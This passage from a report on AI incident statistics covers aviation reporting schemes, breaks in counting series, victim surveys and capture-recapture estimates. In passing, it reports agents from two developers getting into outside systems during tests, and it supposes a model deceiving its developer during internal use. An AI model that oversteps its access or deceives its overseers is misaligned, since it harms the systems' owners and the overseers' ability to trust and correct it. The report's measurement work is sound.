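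In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to end the waiver. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had to drop another 116, more than a quarter of the total, because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond was willing to keep the reports anonymous, but he wanted the FAA to be able to punish violations it discovered by other means.

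His critics replied that the damage was smaller than it looked. Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed. NASA's managers examined about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. Supporters of the waiver argued that thousands of honest accounts of human error were worth more than a few lost penalties.

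The two sides compromised. From 1979, only the person who reported was immune from fines and licence suspensions, and only if the FAA had not previously found that person in violation of its rules. Even then, the FAA could investigate and formally record a violation. The system continued despite these limits and has now received more than 2 million reports.

Denmark's law has similar limits. It gives no immunity for gross negligence or substance abuse, and staff can be fined for not reporting (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024). A country can therefore protect people who report and still punish the worst conduct. The objection still has some force, because immunity lets some ordinary rule-breakers go unpunished, and each country has to decide how many it will accept in return for the information.

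Aviation's approach is hard to copy. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also with NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. By contrast, *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a later programme that drew far more reports from American air traffic controllers than before.

In cybersecurity, CIRCIA offers legal protection for the reports it will require, including limits on their use in court, but the effect of this protection is still unknown. It may not remove every fear about reporting. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, mentions objections that the proposed reports would collect sensitive information from victims.

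Even a popular reporting scheme doesn't measure danger directly. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, examined American reports of near collisions in the air. Pilots could report one whenever they believed it had happened, however far apart the aircraft were. The FAA recorded 777 in 1985, more than in any of the previous three years, but that year had the second-fewest actual collisions in 20 years.

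Sometimes the agency loses reports it has received. In the early 1980s the FAA cited falling numbers of near collisions as evidence of safety, until a consumer group obtained the original reports and found many missing from the database. The FAA then raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

### Who would report an AI incident

Four groups are likely to know about an AI incident, and each has different reasons to report it or not. One group is deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their work or offer it to customers, such as a bank with a chatbot.

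| Group | What they may know | Reasons to report | Reasons to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, test results and failures in internal use | Legal duties, and proof that it acted responsibly | Lawsuits, regulators and rivals |
| Deployer | Harm to customers or to its own business | A repair from the developer | Blame for choosing or misusing the system |
| User | The conversation and what happened next | Help, compensation or a warning to others | Embarrassment, effort and not knowing whom to tell |
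| Employee | Internal warnings and how managers responded | Preventing a repeat | Retaliation |

Developers know the most about their models and often have the most to lose from reporting an incident. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that incident reports could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database, replied that a company has to show in court that it acted reasonably, and that taking part in a reporting system is evidence that it did. Both could be right, since a report might help a company that fixed the fault promptly and harm one that ignored it.

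Competition can also discourage voluntary reporting, because the most honest developer may appear to have the most dangerous products. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one. Developers might all gain from a complete count, but none gains much by reporting first, which is an argument for making reporting compulsory rather than relying on goodwill.

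Pustozerova and colleagues warn that developers' fear of exposing intellectual property can also lead to under-reporting. They add that an attacker might cause an incident at a competitor so that the compulsory report reveals confidential information. They suggest keeping detailed logs but disclosing only part of them, and cite EU aviation law as proof that a law can both require reporting and protect the person who reports.

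Outsiders are much more likely to discover some incidents than others. A company may notice if an agent breaks into its system, but outsiders may never find out that a model deceived its developer during internal use if nobody was harmed. Developers' reports are therefore likely to overrepresent incidents that others could have discovered anyway, unless the law gives inspectors access to internal records.

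Deployers and users will often complain to the company they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. Someone harmed by a bank's chatbot would probably complain to the bank, which might not pass the complaint to the developer. Some developers have no channel for reports of harm, and existing forms don't always have a place to describe the harm.

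Employees of AI developers resemble pilots more closely than the developers themselves do. A pilot who reports a mistake risks a job or a licence, and immunity removes much of that risk. A developer that reports its own failure may also be protecting its profits, so the case for limiting its immunity is stronger. But unions help run some of the reporting programmes in American aviation, and Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has almost no unions.

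Combining reporting channels can fill some of these gaps. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend using mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and watchdogs. They found that reliance on voluntary reporting in American healthcare had left out incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. A combined system would capture more incidents, but it should publish a separate count for each channel so that readers don't mistake extra reports from a new public form for a rise in AI failures.

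### Disclosure followed by investigation

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their agents had got into outside systems during tests, and both now face questions from regulators. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

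Other developers might conclude that disclosure attracts investigators, and say less. The Dutch controllers reacted this way, but they faced criminal charges as individuals. A company with lawyers and a public reputation may behave differently.

The inquiries could also increase disclosure. If investigators obtain internal records and find incidents that a company hid, developers will think hidden incidents are more likely to be discovered. If investigators also punish hiding an incident more severely than the incident itself, reporting will seem less risky by comparison. Developers might then disclose even trivial events, much as listed companies did under the SEC's rule.

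An independent auditor with access to the developers' internal logs could find out which of these had happened by counting the incidents each company knew about before and after the inquiries began, and checking what share of them it had disclosed. A later rise or fall in published agent incidents would not be enough to tell, because the agents and the amount of testing will also have changed.

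## What happens to a trend when the counting rules change

A count can jump when the people who keep it change the rules, even if detection and reporting stay the same. Statisticians call this a break in series. The figures before and after the break measure different things, and a chart that joins them with a line may show a rise or fall that never happened.

### The American total that fell by more than half

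US federal agencies reported 5,503 incidents in fiscal 2006 and 77,183 in fiscal 2015, a fourteenfold increase. The total then fell 56% the next year, to 33,632. Wilshusen (2017) presented these figures to a committee of Congress on behalf of GAO, the government's auditor, in *Cybersecurity Actions Needed to Strengthen U.S. Capabilities*.

Under new reporting rules, the agencies no longer had to report attempted scans and probes, in which an outsider checks a network for weak points without getting in. They also no longer had to report "non-cyber" incidents, such as losing a printed list of names and Social Security numbers. An official at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that these changes were the likely reason for the fall, and that better blocking was another possible reason.

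OMB wrote that the new data "does not show a decrease in incidents from prior years". The government's acting chief information security officer, Grant Schneider, also ruled out a direct comparison, according to Nextgov's *White House’s Annual Cyber Report Counts 30,000 Incidents*.

Under the old rules, agencies had to categorise each incident and look for its root cause, which delayed their reports to US-CERT, the federal centre that received them. Under the new rules, they had to report within an hour of confirming an impact and could look for the cause later. The change helped the people who respond to attacks and was not intended to make the figures look better, but as a side effect, counts from before and after it were no longer comparable.

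OMB's total for fiscal 2016 was 30,899, 2,733 lower than GAO's. Neither explained the gap, but OMB describes a clean-up that probably accounts for it. Late that fiscal year, US-CERT began reviewing the records with the agencies to remove scans, non-cyber incidents and duplicates. A duplicate could arise when an automated system such as EINSTEIN logged an event and an employee also reported it. GAO gave its figure a month before OMB published, and may have used records from an earlier stage of the clean-up.

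### How much of the fall the new rules explain

OMB's *Annual Report to Congress Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2016) breaks down incidents from the last year under the old rules for the 24 largest agencies, which reported 97% of all incidents. It lists 12,217 non-cyber incidents and 25,675 in a category called "other". About 59% of the "other" incidents were attempted access, mostly scans and probes. Removing both groups gives a rough idea of how many incidents would have remained under the new rules.

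| The 24 largest agencies | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2015, old rules | 75,087 |
| Attempted access, including scans and probes | about 15,100 |
| Non-cyber incidents | 12,217 |
| Fiscal 2015 without these two groups | about 47,700 |
| Fiscal 2016, new rules | 29,613 |

The two groups account for about 27,400 of the 45,500 incidents that disappeared, or 60%. That leaves a fall of about 18,100. Removing duplicates and focusing on incidents that had an impact probably caused some of it. Better blocking and a real drop in attacks may also have contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each one mattered. The estimate assumes that the two groups would have stayed the same size in 2016. If scans had kept growing, the new rules would explain more of the fall.

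The growth before the counting rules changed also looks different when broken down by category. The large agencies reported 12% more incidents in 2015 than in 2014, an increase of 7,891. The "other" category alone grew by 11,145, so all the remaining categories together fell by 6%. At the time, OMB attributed the rise to more security events and better detection. Much of it was probably a rise in reports of failed attempts to gain access.

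Even the long rise from 2006 wasn't counted under one set of rules. US-CERT last revised the old categories in 2007, so the first figure in the series predates that revision. The number of agencies covered may also have changed. For 2014, GAO reported 67,168 incidents, while OMB reported 69,851. GAO's figure is only 28 below OMB's subtotal for the large agencies, which suggests that it left out the small ones. GAO's 2015 figure included them. From 2014 to 2015, the total rose 15% by GAO's figures and 10% by OMB's.

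### The federal series since 2016

The table uses OMB's totals and notes the changes that affect comparisons. The 2018 and 2019 figures are from Security Magazine's *White House Says Fewer Cybersecurity Incidents Affected Federal Networks in 2019* (2020), and the 2020 figure is from GovWin IQ.

| Fiscal year | Incidents | Change in rules or records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60,753 | |
| 2014 | 69,851 | |
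| 2015 | 77,183 | Last year of the old rules |
| 2016 | 30,899 | New rules, and a clean-up of the records |
| 2017 | 35,277 | Another revision due in April 2017 |
| 2018 | 31,107 | |
| 2019 | 28,581 | |
| 2020 | 30,819 | |
| 2022 | 29,319 | OMB corrected this total a year later |
| 2023 | 32,211 | Agencies mention new ways of tracking events |

Since the break, the total has moved between about 28,600 and 35,300 with no clear direction. Even these years are not fully comparable. FedScoop's *Federal cyber-incidents were down in 2016* reported that the guidelines due in April 2017 no longer seemed to exclude non-cyber incidents. Those guidelines would have applied to half of fiscal 2017, when the total rose by 14%. How much of the rise came from paper records is unknown.

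Correcting a past count can affect a trend as much as new counting rules can. GAO's *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation* (2024) gives 30,659 incidents for fiscal 2022, probably the total before OMB corrected it to 29,319. That 4% correction nearly doubled the growth rate for 2023, from 5% to the 9.9% OMB published.

Categories change as well. In its report for 2016, OMB listed 11,802 incidents with an "other" attack vector and 64 cases of impersonation. Its later figure for "other" in 2016 is 11,866, the sum of the two. The difference is trivial here, but merging one large category into another could make the first disappear and the second appear to surge.

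The 2016 reform changed which minor events the total includes, but minor events still make up nearly all of it. In fiscal 2023, all but 608 of the 32,229 incidents in OMB's severity table had a "baseline" rating, which the government's scale describes as "unsubstantiated or inconsequential".

### Breaks that make a count rise

New questions and mergers usually push a total up. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a large sample of residents about crimes against them, added its first full set of questions on fraud and computer misuse in October 2015. In the year to September 2016, the first full year with the new questions, it estimated 3.6 million frauds and 2 million computer misuse offences, on top of 6.2 million crimes in the categories it already covered. The headline total was therefore 11.8 million, nearly double the figure for the older categories alone.

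The total had roughly doubled because the survey now counted new offences, not because crime had doubled. The Office for National Statistics published the total with and without those offences, so readers could still compare the 6.2 million without them with earlier years. This continued the survey's old trend and started a second one that included the new offences.

New Zealand had a similar break when its NCSC took over CERT NZ, the agency that handled reports from the public and small businesses. The New Zealand NCSC had recorded 316 incidents of potential national significance in the year to June 2023. Its first combined total, for the following year, was 7,122, more than 22 times as many. The NCSC also reported that 343 of those incidents were potentially nationally significant, so the comparable count rose by 9%.

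### Joining a broken series

If an agency can't keep publishing the old figure, it can count one period under both sets of rules and use the ratio to convert earlier years. Suppose it counts 1,000 incidents in year 1 under the old rules. In year 2 it counts 1,200 under the old rules and 500 under the new ones. The new rules keep about 42% of what the old rules counted, so the estimate for year 1 on the new basis is:

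**1,000 × 500 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 417**

The joined series starts at 417, rises to 500 and continues with counts made under the new rules. It preserves the 20% growth the agency measured under the old rules.

This works only if the mix of incidents stayed the same, so that the new rules would have kept 42% of them in year 1 too. Suppose the new rules exclude only scans, and scans more than doubled between the two years.

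| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 300 | 700 |
| Break-ins | 700 | 500 |
| Total under the old rules | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| True total under the new rules | 700 | 500 |
| Joined series, using one ratio | 417 | 500 |

Break-ins fell by 29%, but the joined series shows a rise of 20% because the single ratio added the growth in scans, which the series is supposed to exclude. The federal figures were at risk of the same error, since "other" incidents grew by 77% in the last year before the break while the rest declined.

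Converting each category separately avoids the problem. In the example, the ratio for scans is 0 and the ratio for break-ins is 1, which gives the correct 700 for year 1. This works only if the agency kept its old counts by category and the categories have not changed.

An agency can also estimate the ratio from a sample. If staff classify 400 randomly chosen incidents from year 2 under both sets of rules and 42% qualify under the new ones, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The year 1 estimate would then be between about 370 and 465. That may be good enough for a chart, and it takes far less work than recounting everything. The sample has to include incidents that only the old rules cover, so staff must draw it before people stop reporting them.

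The US government's new incident reporting guidelines took effect in October 2014, but agencies could keep using the old ones until the end of September 2015. For that year, OMB published only the data from the old system. If a few agencies had filed every incident under both systems, analysts could have calculated the ratio between the two counts.

Without an overlap between the old and new counts, the ratio of the first new total to the last old one is an unreliable way to adjust earlier years. For the federal series, that ratio is 0.40, which would turn the 5,503 incidents of 2006 into about 2,200. Using it assumes that the underlying number of incidents did not change between 2015 and 2016, although the series is supposed to measure such changes. It also assumes that scans and paper records made up the same share of reports in 2006 as in 2015, after the government had installed automatic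 sensors across its networks.

Errors compound when a series has several breaks. If an analyst multiplies three ratios and each is 10% too high, the earliest figures will be 33% too high.

### Changes of method in the AI databases

The AI databases are younger than the federal series, but their rules have already changed. In 2022, two years after the AI Incident Database opened to the public, McGregor and two colleagues proposed treating "issues" and "variants" separately because submissions that did not qualify as incidents were accumulating. Grouping repeated cases as variants lowers the number of entries, but readers can't tell from the yearly totals by how much.

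A change in where editors look can have a clearer effect on a trend. Without the 15 or so entries from Atherton's search of the Kosovo press, the 36% rise between two of the database's quarterly roundups would have been about 22%.

The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The 2019 version referred to systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the new one added "content". This was a sensible update, because a faked video is not obviously any of the first three. Someone who counted incidents strictly by the old definition might have excluded much of the harm from image generators and chatbots, and would have seen a sudden surge in recorded incidents after the change.

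The OECD's combined total also depends on whether it includes hazards, which made up 37% of it in spring 2026. If the OECD dropped them from the headline figure, the total would immediately fall by more than a third, much as the federal total fell when agencies stopped reporting scans. Because the monitor labels hazards separately, an analyst could still remove them from earlier years and avoid a break in the trend.

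An automated monitor's trend can break even when its written rules stay the same. Suppose the OECD replaced the language model that sorts its monitor's 150,000 articles a day, and the new model wrongly accepted one more article in every 100,000. That would add about 550 articles a year, or 550 false incidents if each article was about a different event. The new model could also reject stories that the old one accepted. Running both models on the same month of news would show the net effect, and the OECD could use the ratio of the two counts to join the old and new series.

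MIT's tracker has a milder version of this problem, because switching to a new language model could move incidents from "false or misleading information" to another heading without changing the total. A sudden rise under one heading with an equal fall under another would be a warning sign.

### When "AI" and "news" change their meaning

Some changes build up slowly and have no date that a footnote could give. AI statistics are prone to two of them.

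A count of AI incidents can rise because people start calling more things AI. Companies now build language models into search engines, office programs and customer service lines, and some also use the term for older software that follows fixed rules. If a bank's fraud filter wrongly froze an account ten years ago, a journalist would probably have blamed "a computer error", but might blame AI today. If ordinary software causes 1,000 newsworthy failures every year and the share that journalists attribute to AI grows from 5% to 30%, a count based on news reports rises from 50 to 300 even though the number of failures stays the same.

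The label "AI" can also come to cover fewer systems. People once regarded reading handwriting and planning a route as AI problems, but most now think of them as phone features. If a navigation app directs a driver into a river, the news story may not mention AI. The label can therefore widen for some kinds of system and narrow for others, so no single correction would fix the total.

A database can limit this drift by recording what the system was and what it did, for example "language model that answers customers' questions" or "fixed formula that scores benefit claims". A later analyst can then apply one definition of AI to every year. The news story behind an entry often lacks this detail, in which case the database has to list the type of system as unknown.

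What counts as news also drifts. In 2023, two New York lawyers made headlines around the world after filing a court brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By 2025, courts had caught hundreds of such filings, and most got little attention outside the legal press. Suppose newspapers cover 9 of the 10 cases of a new kind of failure in its first year, and 10 of the 1,000 cases in its fourth year. A news-based database would show 9 incidents and then 10, so a hundredfold increase would look like almost no change.

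This affects common failures most. Reporters are drawn to a first death or a first arrest because it is new, and to failures involving famous companies. Database editors may also lose interest in repeated failures, especially if they want to collect lessons rather than more examples of a problem developers already know. News-based counts are therefore likely to be better for finding when a type of failure first appeared than for finding whether it has since become more common.

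Counting only stories from the same newspapers each year would remove the effect of adding new sources, but it wouldn't correct for those newspapers covering a type of incident less once it was no longer new. To correct for that, an analyst needs records that don't depend on novelty, such as court rulings for incidents involving invented citations.

The two drifts can also cancel out. A wider meaning of "AI" raises the number of entries while fading interest lowers it, so the trend could look flat even if both have changed a lot.

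### What to keep so that old entries can be recounted

A database that keeps its raw material can apply tomorrow's rules to today's incidents. One that keeps only its totals can't. The most useful records are these:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The full text of each source, with its publication date | Judging the case again under new rules, even if the web page has gone |
| Submissions that editors or software rejected, with the reason | Recounting after the rules become broader |
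| Separate dates for the harm, the first report and the database entry | Telling new incidents from old ones that editors found late |
| The rules in force when someone made each decision | Finding the date of a break |
| The list of news sources and search terms, with the dates of any changes | Separating extra searching from extra incidents |
| The exact language model and instructions, if software did the sorting | Running the old method on new stories and the new method on old ones |
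| Dated copies of the whole database | Seeing what the totals were before later additions and corrections |

Rejected submissions are the easiest to overlook. If a database narrows its rules, its editors can remove accepted entries that no longer qualify. If it broadens them, the editors need the rejected submissions to find cases that now qualify, or earlier years will appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. Similarly, if the government decided to count the scans that federal agencies stopped reporting, it would have to start from the day the rule changed or ask each agency to search whatever logs it still had.

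Storing the full text of news stories can raise copyright problems for a public database. Its maintainers can keep a private copy for recounts and publish only a summary and a link. Reports that contain medical details or chat logs also need care, and an editor may have to remove names before storing them.

Dated copies of a database, which the AI Incident Database already publishes, also allow a fairer comparison between recent years, because editors have had the same amount of time to find each year's cases. Suppose a database holds 220 incidents dated 2024 at the end of that year. A year later, it holds 300 incidents dated 2024 and 280 dated 2025. Comparing the two year-end counts, 220 and 280, shows a 27% rise. Using only the later copy would show a 7% fall, from 300 to 280, but editors had an extra year to find the 2024 cases.

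## Surveys and cross-checks that estimate what was never reported

Even a database with consistent rules contains only the incidents that someone reported. To estimate the dark figure, the number of incidents never reported, statisticians need evidence from outside the database. They can survey victims, or compare two incomplete lists and use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both missed.

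### How the two British surveys work

Britain runs one survey of organisations and another of individuals. Ipsos, a research company, runs the Cyber Security Breaches Survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. According to the technical report on the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, Ipsos drew businesses at random from a commercial database and charities from official registers. Interviewers asked for the senior person most responsible for cyber security and talked to them for about 24 minutes, nearly always by phone. The survey excluded sole traders and most public bodies.

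Respondents say which breaches or attacks they noticed in the past 12 months, then answer further questions used to determine which were crimes. A phishing email counts as a crime only if someone engaged with it, such as by opening an attachment, or if the attackers tailored it to the organisation. If an intruder breaks in and then installs ransomware, the two acts count as one crime.

Among all businesses, 43% had noticed a breach or attack and 19% had been victims of a cyber crime. The margin of error for a result near 50% is 2.6 percentage points either way, so the 43% represents between about 575,000 and 650,000 businesses. An earlier fall in that share, from 50% to 43% in one year, was too large to be explained by chance. The share of businesses that were victims of cyber crime went from 22% to 20% to 19% over three years, which could easily be chance.

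The margin of error covers only chance differences in which businesses were sampled. It doesn't cover the possibility that victims are more or less willing than others to take part. Only 7% of the businesses that Ipsos tried to reach completed an interview, or 13% after allowing for unusable and ineligible records. That adjusted rate was 27% in the 2020 survey. With so few taking part, very different true shares of victims could produce the same survey result, as these invented numbers show.

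| | Victims keen to talk | Victims reluctant to talk |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that noticed a breach | 30% | 60% |
| Share of those that respond | 10% | 5% |
| Share of other businesses that respond | 5.7% | 10% |
| Overall response rate | 7% | 7% |
| Breached share among respondents | 43% | 43% |

These are extreme cases. The technical report suggests that organisations with serious incidents may be less inclined to take part, but it has no direct evidence of this. If the bias is the same every year, the trend is still usable. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* recommended stating the margin of error more plainly, which would help readers judge sampling error but not bias from who chooses to take part.

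The results also depend on whether businesses detect incidents. In the survey, 69% of large businesses and 42% of those with fewer than ten employees had noticed a breach or attack. Criminals may well prefer large targets, but large businesses also have more staff and software to detect intruders.

Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which covers individuals, visit households and question people aged 16 and over about the past year. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) puts the response rate at 48% for the year to March 2026, much higher than for the business survey. The crime survey leaves out businesses, as well as people living in places such as care homes and student halls.

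### Recorded offences beside the survey estimate

Report Fraud, the police-run service that replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, records computer misuse offences. The ONS bulletin for the year to June 2026 gives both Report Fraud's count and the survey estimate.

| Year to June | Survey estimate | Recorded offences | Recorded as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 663,000 | 57,245 | 8.6% |
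| 2026 | 817,000 | 62,241 | 7.6% |

The survey estimate is about 13 incidents for every offence recorded in the latest year. Subtracting the recorded offences from that estimate gives roughly 755,000 unrecorded incidents, known as the dark figure.

The subtraction is rough because the two sources don't cover quite the same events. Recorded crime can include offences against businesses and children, which the survey leaves out, so the recorded share for adults is probably lower than 7.6%. The periods also differ, because people interviewed in July 2025 were describing crimes from as far back as July 2024.

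The crime survey also asks victims whether they reported the offence, which gives a second way to measure the gap. In an earlier year, victims reported only about 1 in 14 computer misuse offences (7%) to the police or Action Fraud, according to Turner's news article *ONS*. That share is close to the one in the table.

The survey estimate changes a lot from year to year. It fell by 32% in the year to March 2025, to 692,000, and has since risen again. Some of this is chance, because few people in any sample are victims. The latest estimate is about 1.7 incidents for every 100 people aged 16 and over. If interviewers spoke to 30,000 people, they would hear of about 500 incidents, and chance could move that number by about 9% either way. A 23% rise in one year is larger than chance would usually produce, but a 5% rise could easily be chance.

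Surveys are especially useful when the reporting system itself changes. The trade body UK Finance passed on 79% more reports of fraud in the year to June 2026, mainly because its members had become more involved. The survey estimate of fraud rose by 11%, so anyone relying on the reports alone would have greatly overestimated the increase.

### Why surveys measure losses badly

A yes-or-no question limits how much any one respondent can distort a survey's estimate. If one person in a sample of 1,000 wrongly claims to be a victim, the estimated share of victims rises by a tenth of a percentage point. But if the question is about money, one wrong answer can distort the estimate by any amount.

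Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, worked out what one answer can do. Suppose researchers question 1,000 people in a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so a single person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate:

**$50,000 × 200,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion**

These errors don't cancel out because reported losses can't go below zero. Someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. The paper's title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must be equal. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very high numbers. Researchers can detect that error by comparing the men's answers with the women's, but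 they have no second group for checking claims about cyber losses.

Losses are also rare and very uneven. If 2% of people suffer a crime, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 victims. If their losses are as unequal as American wealth, about half of the national estimate will come from one person. A larger sample reduces this problem but doesn't correct for people who invent answers. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% make things up, up to half of the reported cases could be false.

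The US Federal Trade Commission surveyed nearly 5,000 people about identity theft in 2006 and estimated the total loss at $15.6 billion. It excluded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion, one of them a claim of $999,999 for "theft of intellectual property". The commission was probably right to exclude them, but including them would have raised the 2006 estimate to $52.9 billion, in line with its estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008.

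Florêncio and Herley concluded that no faith whatever could be placed in the cyber crime surveys of the time. That is fair for estimates of total losses, but too harsh for a well-designed survey that asks only whether something happened. The British survey now largely follows their advice on reporting costs. Its latest edition no longer includes average costs, and it carries a warning against scaling its cost figures up to the whole economy. Instead, it gives the median, which a single huge answer can't distort, and a few higher percentiles. Only one in 20 affected businesses put the cost of its worst breach above £4,000.

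Counts of crimes have a milder form of the same problem. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* estimates that UK businesses suffered 5.19 million cyber crimes in a year, nearly all of them phishing. Business victims experienced 19 crimes on average, but the median was three. If every victim had suffered three, the total would have been about 800,000, so most of the 5.19 million comes from a minority of businesses that reported very high numbers. In the previous year's survey, 12 respondents gave numbers above 999, which interviewers had to enter as 999. Ipsos has since raised the limit to 9,999 for several questions. Among 400 equally weighted victims, one answer of 9,999 would raise the average by 25.

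### How the £14.7 billion estimate was made

British officials often put the cost of cyber attacks at £14.7 billion a year. That figure comes from KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), which the government commissioned. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, used the Breaches Survey to find the share of businesses that had suffered a harmful attack costing more than £500. It multiplied that share by the number of UK businesses, then by an average cost for each size of firm.

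| Employees | Businesses with a significant attack | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 70,242 | £152,766 | £10.7 billion |
| 10 to 49 | 10,357 | £236,832 | £2.5 billion |
| 50 to 249 | 2,880 | £216,818 | £0.6 billion |
| 250 or more | 1,229 | £712,349 | £0.9 billion |
| All | 84,708 | | £14.7 billion |

Almost three-quarters of the total comes from the smallest firms, where the calculation is weakest. The average costs come from a dataset of publicly known incidents, mostly in the United States, and an attack on a tiny company rarely becomes public unless it is unusually bad. KPMG applied these averages to every British firm that had lost more than £500, so a shop that lost £600 adds £152,766 to the total.

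KPMG made this choice because businesses' answers to the Breaches Survey probably understate the cost of an attack, which many of them don't track. KPMG also found that its average for education matched confidential data on attacks against English state schools. But a typical corner shop's losses are unlikely to resemble those in an American database of public incidents.

KPMG also applied the Breaches Survey's results to 2.7 million businesses, including many with no employees, although the survey represents only the 1.4 million that have employees. If the count of the smallest firms included only those with employees, the total would be about £9 billion.

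KPMG's choice of average pushes the total down. It used the geometric mean, which multiplies the costs of all n attacks together and takes the nth root, because a few enormous losses would otherwise dominate the average. This gives a better idea of a typical attack but a worse basis for a total. If three attacks cost £1,000, £10,000 and £1 million, the geometric mean is about £21,500. Multiplying that by three gives about £65,000, although the victims lost more than £1 million.

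KPMG calls the result "indicative only". DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) also urges caution, but it gives £14.7 billion without a range. It gives a range of £1 billion to £8.5 billion for a separate estimate of the cost of stolen intellectual property, and warns readers not to add the two estimates together.

Changing one input at a time roughly shows how wide the missing range should be. If an average attack on the smallest firms cost £15,000 instead of £152,766, the total would be about £5 billion. *Cyber attacks cost UK businesses 3.7 billion pounds in litigation*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, puts the cost to large businesses alone at £11.7 billion, 13 times KPMG's figure for that group. Using Gallagher's figure in the last row would raise the total to about £25 billion, although the two firms may define "large" differently.

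Estimates for a single attack can differ just as much. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* cites a cost of £1.9 billion for the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Constantin (2026), in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*, gives the direct costs reported by the company as about £196 million. The larger figure is 13% of KPMG's total for the whole country.

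The number has been repeated with fewer of its caveats as it has spread. Constantin reports that the NCSC's latest annual review cites it as the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations. But KPMG's model covers only businesses, and its American cost data include accidental disclosures and system failures, which involve no attacker and together make up 7% of the costs.

### Estimating a total from two lists

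Capture-recapture can estimate unreported incidents without a survey. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. For incidents, two separate lists replace the two catches.

Suppose a regulator has a list of 200 incidents, an insurer has a list of 150, and 50 incidents are on both. The insurer's list contains 50 of the regulator's 200, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, then its 150 incidents are a quarter of the total, which must be 600:

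**200 × 150 ÷ 50 = 600**

The two lists contain 300 different incidents between them, and an estimated 300 more are on neither, for a total of 600. Because the overlap is small, chance alone gives a range of roughly 480 to 710 for that total.

The method requires both lists to cover the same kind of event, place and period. Staff must also match the entries correctly, which is difficult when reports leave out names. If they recognised only 25 of the 50 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 1,200.

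The lists must also be independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor fail this test because both rely on news reports. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents happen and the press covers 300. One database picks up 200 of the 300 and the other picks up 150. Even if each chooses its stories without regard to the other, about 100 will be on both lists, and the formula gives:

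**200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300**

The figure of 300 includes only incidents that reached the news, so it would be the same if the true total were 10,000. The calculation could show how thoroughly the two databases cover press reports, but not how many incidents the press missed.

Lists from different kinds of source can also produce an estimate that is too low, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both. Suppose each list includes 80% of 100 serious incidents and 10% of 900 minor ones. Each list then has 170 incidents, 73 of which are on both, so the estimate is only 396. Estimating the serious and minor incidents separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 1,000.

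A better pair of lists for AI incidents might be hospital records and complaints to developers, with separate estimates by severity. A third list would help analysts check whether two of the lists depend on each other. Adding more lists cannot reveal incidents that have no chance of appearing on any of them, such as a rejection that the applicant never recognises as unfair.

### Which method suits which AI harm

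The right method depends on how common a harm is and who can see it.

| Kind of harm | Example | Most useful source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and acute | A death in a driverless car | Individual reports and investigations | Some cases never reach the investigators |
| Widespread and visible to the victim | Sexual deepfakes | Surveys | Victims may not know about the harm or how someone caused it |
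| Private | A chatbot encouraging self-harm | Provider data | Outsiders can't easily check the provider's count |
| Diffuse | Software that is slightly biased against one group | Comparisons between groups | The groups may differ in other ways |

Surveys are nearly useless for rare harms. If chatbots contributed to one death per million people a year, a survey of 10,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including a case, and people who have died can't respond. ONS likewise prefers police records to its own survey for robbery, because the survey sample contains so few victims. For rare events, an investigator's account of each case is more useful than an estimate.

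Data from AI providers work well for counting harms that happen in private conversations, such as conversations about suicide, on which OpenAI has already published estimates. A survey about suicide would miss people who were ashamed to answer, and a news database would record mostly deaths.

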